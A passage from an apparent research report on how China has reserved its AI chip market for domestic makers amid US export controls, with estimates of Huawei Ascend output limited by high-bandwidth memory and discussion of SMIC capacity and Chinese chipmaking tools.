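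The whitelist lasted three and a half years and Brazil's market reserve about fifteen, but the whitelist may have ended sooner partly because Chinese battery makers had succeeded. By 2019 CATL was the world's largest maker of electric car batteries, so the Chinese government risked little by giving in to foreign complaints. In Brazil, Collor had to end protection for firms that mostly could not survive without it.

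## How China's AI chip market came to be reserved for Chinese makers

China has tried to build a chip industry since the 1960s, with modest results before 2022. Goldberg and colleagues cite estimates that China had 7% of world chip fabrication, none of it at the frontier, and less than 1% of the market for chip design software. They do not think China spent unusually little or much for the size of its market. They are more convinced by political scientist John David Minnich's explanation that China had too little bargaining power to make foreign chip companies share their technology.

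### Why China could not trade its market for know-how

Minnich (2022), in *Re-Innovation Nation*, studied rules that let foreign firms into the Chinese market only if they share technology with Chinese firms. These rules include joint-venture requirements, local content rules and preferences in government purchasing. China had 53 such rules in 2002 and 339 in 2012. The rules worked well in wind power. From 2005, every new wind farm had to get 70% of its equipment from factories in China, so foreign turbine makers opened factories there. Gamesa, a Spanish turbine maker, estimated that it had trained more than 500 Chinese suppliers by 2009.

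China never imposed sector-wide rules of this kind on chips. It arranged some joint ventures case by case in the 1980s and 1990s, but these disappointed officials, and in 2000 it welcomed chip investment from firms of any ownership under a policy known as Document 18. Minnich argues that this was because most imported chips went into products that Chinese factories then exported. A turbine maker that refused China's terms lost Chinese wind farms as customers, but a chipmaker that refused lost much less, because its final customers were abroad and China needed the factory jobs.

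Minnich's data on other industries fit this account. China was more than twice as likely to use such rules in strategic industries with the least processing for re-export as in those with the most. The evidence on chips comes largely from interviews. Minnich considers whether chips were too difficult for such rules to help, and replies that China used the rules freely for civilian aircraft, which are also very hard to make. In the published version, *Re-innovation nation*, Minnich (2025) also blames divisions within the Chinese bureaucracy.

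AI chips are different, because the Chinese companies that install them in data centres are the final users. By Minnich's reasoning, China should now be able to demand technology in return for access to its market, as Japan did in the 1960s. But the US government decides what Nvidia may sell to China, and it is very unlikely to let the company hand over its designs. China can still exclude Nvidia, but it can no longer expect to gain much know-how in return for market access.

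### US controls and the first Chinese warnings

The US half of this chronology is well documented because the government publishes its export rules. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange test, so the rules covered those chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed but plenty of fast memory.

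In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 in China, and sales stopped. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences. In August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

By then Chinese officials had begun to object. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing calls in the US Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator announced the summons publicly, but the advice to buyers emerged only through news reports. In August several outlets reported, based on unnamed sources, that officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. A year later Gao (2026), in *Chinese companies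 are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers*, still described the chip as one that Beijing had urged technology firms not to use.

In September 2025 the Financial Times, again citing unnamed sources, reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a graphics card that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the US rules. The order may not have blocked many sales. According to *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (권, 2026), Chinese firms had been avoiding the card because they thought it too expensive for its performance.

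### Orders, lists and cheap electricity

The government issued its broadest purchasing rule in November 2025 without announcing it. eWEEK's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* (2025) relays a Reuters report, based on two unnamed sources, that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and regulators would review projects further along case by case. Most large Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the order, if applied strictly, would cover most of the market. Nvidia still shipped hundreds of thousands of cards to China in the following months, so either many buyers fell outside the order or officials made many exceptions.

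In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the industry ministry had added AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, to a list of approved suppliers for public bodies and state-owned companies. The list resembles the battery whitelist that the government published in 2015, but reports of the chip list rest on unnamed sources.

Officials have also tried to make Chinese chips cheaper to run. *Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a comment from the German China-research institute MERICS, describes energy subsidies for data centres that use them. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so the subsidies offset part of the cost of choosing them. The Financial Times reported that they cut electricity bills by up to half in some provinces. Cheap power can also influence companies that build with their own money, unlike an order about state-funded projects.

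The planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said publicly on 22 May 2026 that it would guide Chinese AI models to adapt to Chinese chips, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (May 25)* (2026). Adapting a model means changing its software so that it runs well on a different chip. The statement did not oblige anyone to buy Chinese chips. At the same press conference, the commission's spokeswoman said that China had never required technology companies to reject foreign investment, according to Zhang's *China backs tech firms' deeper integration into global networks* (2026). Her denial was about investment, so it does not contradict the reported orders on chips.

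Bloomberg News has also reported a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years. According to Gao, Chinese companies would supply at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. The 80% seems to apply to core technologies as a group, so the Chinese share of AI chips could be higher or lower. The plan still allows foreign suppliers, which the order of November 2025 did not.

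### The H200s in Hong Kong

Chinese officials faced a harder choice over the H200 than over the H20. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory, and Chinese chipmakers had nothing to match it. In late 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, reports that the US government began reviewing export applications individually in January 2026.

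By the time Washington relented, Beijing had started steering buyers towards Chinese chips (Associated Press, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump on a state visit to China in May, but afterwards the company still did not know whether it would sell H200s there (Caixin, *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China*, 2026). According to the broker XTB (2026), reports appeared during the visit that China had banned another weakened Nvidia card, the RTX 5090D V2.

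Most later reporting relies on unnamed sources. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, summarizes it. In May Reuters reported that the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials would let some companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, which means running finished models. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, though several big internet companies had each received about 10,000.

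The stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100e in peak arithmetic, probably more than all the AI chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. But the exact figure comes from two people, and it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia said it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that comes to $4,000 each. In October a Chinese university's purchasing record listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, about $64,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Resellers charge much more than Nvidia does, but not enough to explain a sixteenfold difference. Nvidia may have sold much of the stock in earlier quarters or not yet counted it as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

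Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### Why the market-share figures disagree

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2026 range from about a third to nothing. The research firm IDC counts AI accelerator cards shipped. Its figures for 2025 appear in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), and its figures for the first half of 2026 appear in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). MPAK's *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia* (2026) reports a forecast for the whole of 2026 by another research firm, TrendForce. Bloomberg Intelligence surveyed 60 executives about how they divide their spending on accelerators.

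| Source | Period | What it measures | Foreign makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | 2025 | Cards shipped (about 4 million) | Nvidia 55%, AMD 4% | 41% |
| IDC | January–June 2026 | Cards shipped (about 2 million) | Nvidia 34% | Huawei 28%, next four firms 19% |
| TrendForce | 2026, forecast | Share of the AI chip market | Nvidia and AMD 10% | About 90% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Mid-2026 | Share of accelerator budgets | 70% | 30%, expected to reach 46% in a year |

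Huawei shipped about 812,000 cards in 2025, roughly half of the Chinese total, and 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

Timing alone cannot explain the difference between IDC's and TrendForce's figures. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in the first half of 2026. Even if it had shipped none in the second half, total shipments for the year would have to reach 6.8 million for its share to fall to 10%. Other makers would then have had to ship 4.8 million cards in six months, more than twice the market's total for the first half. The two firms are therefore probably counting different things. TrendForce may measure sales by value or leave out weaker cards. Alternatively, it may start from a lower estimate of Nvidia's shipments.

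Huang's statement that Nvidia's share had fallen to zero cannot refer to all cards, given IDC's count. It is closer to the truth for the advanced data-centre chips that Nvidia most wants to sell, but even those sales later resumed for a time, with $2.4 billion reported in November.

Chinese makers have a lower share in the survey partly because it covered executives at software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, so it provides little information about the biggest buyers, such as ByteDance. The 46% figure also describes plans, and companies may not get the chips they plan to buy.

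These figures don't measure compute or show who uses the chips for what. IDC counts an H20 and an H200 as one card each, although the H200 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Nvidia still led in the most demanding work even after Chinese makers had taken more than half of the market.

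### Beijing's reasons

Security is the reason Chinese officials give most openly for reserving the market, and recent history supports it. Washington stopped sales of the H20 for three months in 2025, and in November 2026 it restricted Chinese access to rented chips abroad. A company that builds its data centres around Nvidia chips has to worry about further restrictions. There is much less public evidence for the claim that the H20 might contain a back door.

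The government also wants a domestic chip industry for its own sake. Its Made in China 2025 plan, launched seven years before the US chip controls, aimed to raise the domestic content of core components and materials to 70%, according to American Affairs. Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, calls the current policy "a giant bet" that Chinese chips can compete without slowing China's AI work.

It is harder to show that China was also bargaining with Washington, because the main evidence is timing. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law, while American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks. By turning away H200s, China also signals that access to chips is worth less as a concession than Washington may think. But if China had mainly wanted better chips from the United States, it would probably have accepted the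 H200 in large numbers once it was on offer. Its refusal suggests that security and industrial policy mattered more. The permits for training show that China limited how much it would ask of its AI developers.

### What the buyers want

China's largest AI companies still want Nvidia chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a workstation card weak enough to comply with the US rules, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Chinese customers ordered more than six million of the cards in total, but Nvidia expected to make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027.

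These numbers come from unnamed sources and probably overstate demand. Nvidia told partners that they might get only 5–10% of what they had requested, and buyers who expect to receive a tenth of their order have a reason to ask for ten times what they need. Still, some of the demand is public. One company listed in Shenzhen reportedly disclosed an agreement to buy 20,000 of the cards. The card performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, which Chinese firms had thought overpriced a year earlier, so they seem to have become more desperate for compute.

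Prices in the unofficial market also support this. By late October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The asking price for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, was more than 20 million yuan. Both figures come from a single unnamed source.

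### How closed the market is

China has reserved some parts of its market much more tightly than others. State-funded data centres face a near-ban on foreign chips, at least on paper. Private companies can get some Nvidia H200s for training, with permission. For inference, officials push private companies towards Chinese chips, but have apparently not stopped them from ordering millions of weaker Nvidia cards. Chinese purchasing rules have also not restricted the chips that companies rent abroad, which supply about 30% of their AI compute by one estimate in Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), *Jensen Huang is back*.

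US controls would have closed part of the market anyway, because Nvidia could not legally sell Blackwell data-centre chips in China. Much of Nvidia's decline also came before the strictest Chinese measures. Chinese makers had 41% of shipments in 2025, and the order on state-funded data centres came only that November. Some of that 41% did reflect official pressure, since many local governments that built computing centres in 2025 had implicit instructions to buy Chinese chips.

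By IDC's figures, Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, so it must have shipped roughly 1.2 million in the first half of 2025 and 1 million in the second. Its shipments therefore fell by about a fifth in the second half of 2025, when Chinese officials began to object, and by about a third in the next half-year. The Chinese orders may explain the larger drop, but the H20 was also getting old by then, and the United States was slow to approve its replacement. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) lists both governments' policies as causes without specifying how much each contributed.

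The withheld H200s are the best evidence of the effect of China's own policy, because Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip and Chinese companies wanted it. If all 600,000 had arrived in the first half of 2026, on top of everything else that buyers received, Nvidia's share of cards would have been about 49% instead of 34%. This is an upper estimate, since the chips probably reached Hong Kong over a longer period and some might have replaced other purchases.

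The Chinese policy probably added more to Nvidia's losses than to Chinese chipmakers' sales. According to Kok and colleagues, SMIC's factories were running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers could therefore probably have sold nearly everything they made that year even if Beijing had let the H200s in.

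## What limits Chinese AI chip production

In 2026 Huawei could not make enough AI chips for its existing customers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company admitted this at its September conference. Around the same time, Huawei and three Chinese rivals raised their prices by 20–50%, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Companies short of orders rarely raise prices. Because demand already exceeded supply, reserving more of the market for domestic chipmakers could not have added much output that year.

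The scarcest input was high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more lithography machines or access to TSMC. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) took this as a sign that HBM was what China lacked most. By October 2026 Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it could cost several times as much.

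### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI bases its model of Huawei's chip production on memory supply. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, matches that memory to the chips that can use it, and converts the number of chips to H100 equivalents (H100e).

Much of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is foreign and arrived just before US controls took effect. The US government announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of 13 million that China acquired in total. Most of Samsung's stacks were an older type that fits the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, but not its successor.

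That successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor dies. The 950DT uses HBM, while the 950PR uses cheaper, slower memory, probably from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes its prompt, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating the answer.

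| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM acquired by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI gives the chip counts and the total of 880,000 H100e. The other H100e figures follow from counting each 950 as half an H100, which leaves about 0.8 H100e for each 910C.

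Nvidia's output in 2026 is 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. Huawei's total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

About a third of Huawei's chips used foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and those chips accounted for more than 40% of the total computing power. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026, so Huawei would have to replace most of that memory just to keep production steady.

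The total is more reliable than the breakdown. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 chips for 2025 is close to IDC's count of 812,000, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million in 2026. But IDC counted only 572,000 in the first half of 2026, so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. The 950PR figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The smuggling estimate is even less reliable. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls it highly speculative.

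### Output on Chinese memory alone

To find out what Huawei could sustain without foreign HBM, Epoch AI also models chips built only with HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese company, XMC. In outline, the calculation is

Huawei's output (H100e) = HBM wafers × Huawei's share × usable gigabytes per wafer ÷ gigabytes per chip × H100e per chip

SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting production of 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025, and expects this to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but only 65% by 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers expand. XMC makes an estimated one-tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

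CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Chips completed in 2026 therefore depend on wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026, at a much lower rate. Allowing for both effects cuts the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what 12 months at the full rate would give.

On these assumptions, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM grows from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's grows to nearly 100 million, so Huawei still makes only about 1% as much. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia makes more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

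Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. By that measure, its output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

The 1% figure covers only Huawei. It leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, which account for half of the company's units in 2026.

### From too little memory to weaker chips

Epoch AI splits the gap between the two companies into two parts:

Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

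In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, which together give it nearly 200 times as much total compute. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it still has about 100 times as much total compute.

Epoch AI describes this as a shift in Huawei's constraint from memory supply to chip performance. That fairly describes why Huawei trails Nvidia in 2028, but memory still limits how many chips Huawei can finish that year. This limit is an assumption of the model, and Epoch AI notes that output would be lower if processor dies or packaging ran short first. An extra gigabyte of HBM would still add to Huawei's production in 2028, but much less than it would add to Nvidia's.

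Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's mainly because SMIC, which manufactures them, cannot buy EUV machines. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to remain about double SMIC's until 2030.

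Huawei nevertheless plans to double performance with each new generation. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be four times as powerful as the 950. If denser transistors make it 1.2 times as powerful, the remaining factor of about 3.3 must come mostly from larger dies or more dies in each package. Both make manufacturing failures more common and more expensive. If the plan succeeds, the 970 will nearly match the performance of Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier.

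Huawei has brought forward the training version of the 960 by nine months, which shows that its designers are working quickly. But it still needs HBM to build the chip.

Huawei also compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its next large system links up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. AsiaOne reports that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers. Developers can use these systems for jobs too big for a few weak chips, but the systems need many chips while chips are scarce.

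### CXMT's yields and other uncertain assumptions

CXMT's progress probably matters most to these estimates. In October 2026 it was preparing to start limited production of HBM3E, a newer type of HBM. Two unnamed people told Reuters that only 20–30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's, and that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

Raising the yield from 25% to 70% would nearly triple the usable memory from the same wafers. CXMT could achieve much of this through practice, without better lithography machines, so learning-by-doing could help more here than at a chip designer that is short of memory. However, Epoch AI already assumes that Chinese yields will improve by 2028. Huawei's plans for the 970 also imply that Chinese suppliers will by then make memory between HBM3E and HBM4, which looks optimistic given CXMT's trouble with HBM3E.

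CXMT's HBM3E will probably cost more than foreign equivalents, but CXMT can already count on customers because Chinese chip designers cannot legally buy advanced foreign HBM. US controls have therefore done more than any Chinese rule about AI chips to secure it a market.

CXMT could also shift more of its production to HBM. In 2026 it uses less than 9% of its DRAM wafers for HBM, and SemiAnalysis expects about 20% by 2028. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers. But CXMT first needs equipment to make the vertical wires that run through each stack and to join the dies. Reserved demand might speed up this shift by letting Huawei charge more for its chips and pay CXMT more for memory, but the effect is probably small because HBM is already so scarce that buyers pay smugglers several times the normal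 price.

The estimates for Nvidia are uncertain too. Its Rubin Ultra chip, which makes up most of its output in the 2028 estimate, may have from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte of memory. A version with less memory would let Nvidia build more chips from the same HBM supply and widen the gap. Huawei could likewise pair more processing power with each gigabyte of memory, but it would then need more processor dies, and the bottleneck could move from CXMT to SMIC.

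### What SemiAnalysis got right and wrong

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis named HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025, when much of the discussion was about SMIC. They estimated that CXMT would make enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI's later figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is similar but only partly independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates.

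Patel and colleagues underestimated Huawei's total output. They wrote that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would be unable to make even a million chips in 2026, but it shipped 572,000 in the first half alone. Smuggled HBM explains some of the difference, but the 950PR explains more. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the part of the work where slow memory does the least harm.

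This mistake is a reason for caution about any forecast that treats one scarce input as a fixed limit on output, because a company that cannot get a component has strong reasons to design around it. In this case, the workaround left the 950PR with the same memory capacity as the 910C but only half the bandwidth.

Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory had been plentiful, about 17 times as many as Chinese HBM alone could support. They were arguing for tighter export controls, so a high estimate suited their case. Even if it is several times too high, Huawei could have made far more processor dies than it could have equipped with HBM.

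### Are SMIC's factories full?

SMIC's factories ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). That might suggest processor dies had become scarce as well.

But the figure covers all of SMIC's chips. The company can make the equivalent of about 1.12 million 8-inch wafers a month. Patel and colleagues forecast that its capacity for 7-nanometre and better processes would reach 60,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2026. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so this equals about 135,000 8-inch wafers, or 12% of the total. SMIC could run its older lines at full capacity and still have room on the advanced ones, or the reverse.

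SMIC's managers attribute much of the recent growth in AI-related orders to supporting chips. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, lists specialty memory, controllers and BCD chips, which are used to manage power. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026) reports that the gap between demand for these chips and SMIC's capacity is still widening, and that managers expect wafer supply to stay tight in 2027.

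A rough calculation suggests that the Ascend 950 needs only a modest share of SMIC's advanced capacity. Each chip has two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres, and a 12-inch wafer has room for about 175 such dies. Even if only a tenth of the dies worked, making Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 10,000 wafers a month, a sixth of the forecast capacity. If a third worked, it would take about 3,000.

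SMIC's yields on large dies are still a problem. Huawei gave the 950 smaller dies than the 910C, whose two dies measured about 665 square millimetres each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this because of poor yields at SMIC, since many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. At the defect density in Epoch AI's phone chip example, about 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Because more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, each wafer would produce more than three times as many good ones.

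That trade-off becomes harder from 2027, because Huawei needs more silicon in each package to meet its performance targets. The 950 and 960 depend on SMIC's N+3 process, which makes up only part of SMIC's advanced capacity, and phone processors also use that capacity. Processor dies could therefore become the bottleneck if CXMT expands faster than expected or if N+3 works badly for larger dies.

### Reserving orders for Chinese toolmakers

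CXMT and SMIC need more machines to expand, and US controls limit which ones they can buy. If Chinese factories give Chinese toolmakers steady orders, those toolmakers may eventually learn to make the machines that foreign companies are barred from selling to China. Reserving demand for domestic toolmakers works more slowly than making data centres buy Huawei chips, but it addresses the shortage of machines that limits chip output.

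In 2015 the Chinese government set targets for domestic chipmaking equipment, according to a CSIS study of the industry. By 2020 Chinese companies were to supply half of the machines for 90–32 nanometre processes and half of the lithography machines for 90-nanometre chips. By 2025 they were to supply 30% of the machines for 20–14 nanometre processes and make their own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind of DUV. They were to begin producing EUV machines before 2030.

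China's progress in making its own chipmaking equipment was slower than planned. In 2023, Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% by value of the equipment bought in China and 3.2% of the equipment bought worldwide, by CSIS's count. The research firm Bernstein put their share in China at 15%. In 2024, Bernstein expected China to beat the targets it set in 2015 for chip design and manufacturing, but thought it might miss those for equipment.

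Their share has since grown quickly. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) cites a Chinese research firm's figures that Chinese machines made up about 23% of equipment purchases by value and 35% of installed equipment. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives the 35% figure for 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier. The 23% figure is the one to compare with CSIS's 9.6%, although different organisations compiled them.

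Part of this rise may reflect a fall in foreign sales. Chinese factories stockpiled foreign machines in 2023 and 2024 because they expected tighter controls, and some of those machines were still waiting for installation. Once that buying slowed, the Chinese share would have risen even without growth in Chinese toolmakers' sales. Their sales also grew, however. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026. Their profit margins mostly did not improve, which may be a good sign for their customers, because protected firms without serious competition would usually have raised prices.

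### Did the controls create the toolmakers?

According to data collected by CSIS, research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew extremely fast from 2015, well before the American controls of 2022, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. This is evidence against a simple explanation in which the controls set off a boom.

CSIS offers two explanations. The 2018–20 controls may have made China more eager to build its own tools while still letting its toolmakers buy foreign parts and advice, much of which the 2022 and 2023 controls cut off. Alternatively, stockpiling of foreign machines may have temporarily reduced orders for Chinese ones. CSIS says the data cannot show which explanation is right. The data also leave out Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company, and Huawei's own toolmaking businesses, which may be among the most important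 investors.

The threat of US controls can change a company's behaviour before any take effect. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began a campaign to replace its American suppliers. No significant US controls applied to it then, but a 2018 US ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE had alarmed the whole industry. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full-time, and YMTC formed several partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

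CSIS treats the campaign as evidence of a stronger desire for independence, not of faster progress. But YMTC gave Chinese toolmakers orders and engineering feedback, and toolmakers learn from both. This probably sped up progress before 2022, when the same companies could still get American help, but the effect after that is much less clear.

YMTC plans to buy as much as 70% of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, according to *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026). This target reserves demand for those suppliers much as a government quota would, but YMTC can abandon it if the machines perform poorly. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) notes that the company's most advanced products still depend on foreign tools.

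That flexibility matters because a bad machine can spoil every wafer that passes through it. Brazil's computer makers suffered when the government forced them to use expensive Brazilian parts. A strict equipment quota could similarly hurt SMIC and CXMT by lowering yields when China is short of chips.

Chinese toolmakers have made their largest gains in the equipment that CXMT may need most. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds steady gains in 2025 in etching, cleaning, deposition and ion implantation. Etching machines cut the vertical holes in an HBM stack, and deposition machines help fill them with metal. Chinese tools may therefore ease the memory shortage before they help SMIC print finer circuits, since lithography remains one of China's weakest areas.

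### Lithography

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, moving beyond prototypes towards limited commercial use, according to Li's *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026). The first machines were due to go to SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong that year. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasts this with a forecast published a month earlier by the AI Futures Project that China would make such machines on a commercial scale only in the mid-2030s.

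The forecast may still prove right, because China makes very few chipmaking machines. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts its output at five a year, compared with 130 at ASML.

SMEE has also shown new lithography machines and says more than 90% of their key components are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That share shows how well the company could withstand further export controls, but not how accurately or reliably its machines print.

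Chinese DUV machines are mainly insurance for now. In 2025 Chinese factories could still import some ASML machines capable of making 7-nanometre chips. A Chinese machine of similar quality would protect SMIC if the Netherlands stopped those sales, but it would not let SMIC make much denser chips than it already can.

EUV machines would ease the limits on Chinese chip production, but they are much further off. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a prototype of an EUV light source, one of the machine's most difficult parts. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), it produces 15 watts and is still three to five years from mass production. A complete machine also needs mirrors, positioning systems and other parts, and they must all work together for long periods. China has built a prototype EUV machine, but as of August it had not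 produced any chips.

Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially useful EUV machine within a decade. They suggest that companies publicise prototypes partly to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, says that China announced a home-made DUV machine several years ago but that he has yet to hear of it being used in mass production. China now looks very unlikely to meet its target, set in 2015, of making EUV machines before 2030.

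### The next two to three years

Reserved demand for AI chips will probably do little to raise Chinese output before about 2029. For most of that time, HBM will limit how many chips Huawei can finish, and Chinese chip designers already want more HBM than CXMT can supply. New factories and machines that companies order now will mostly raise output in later years.

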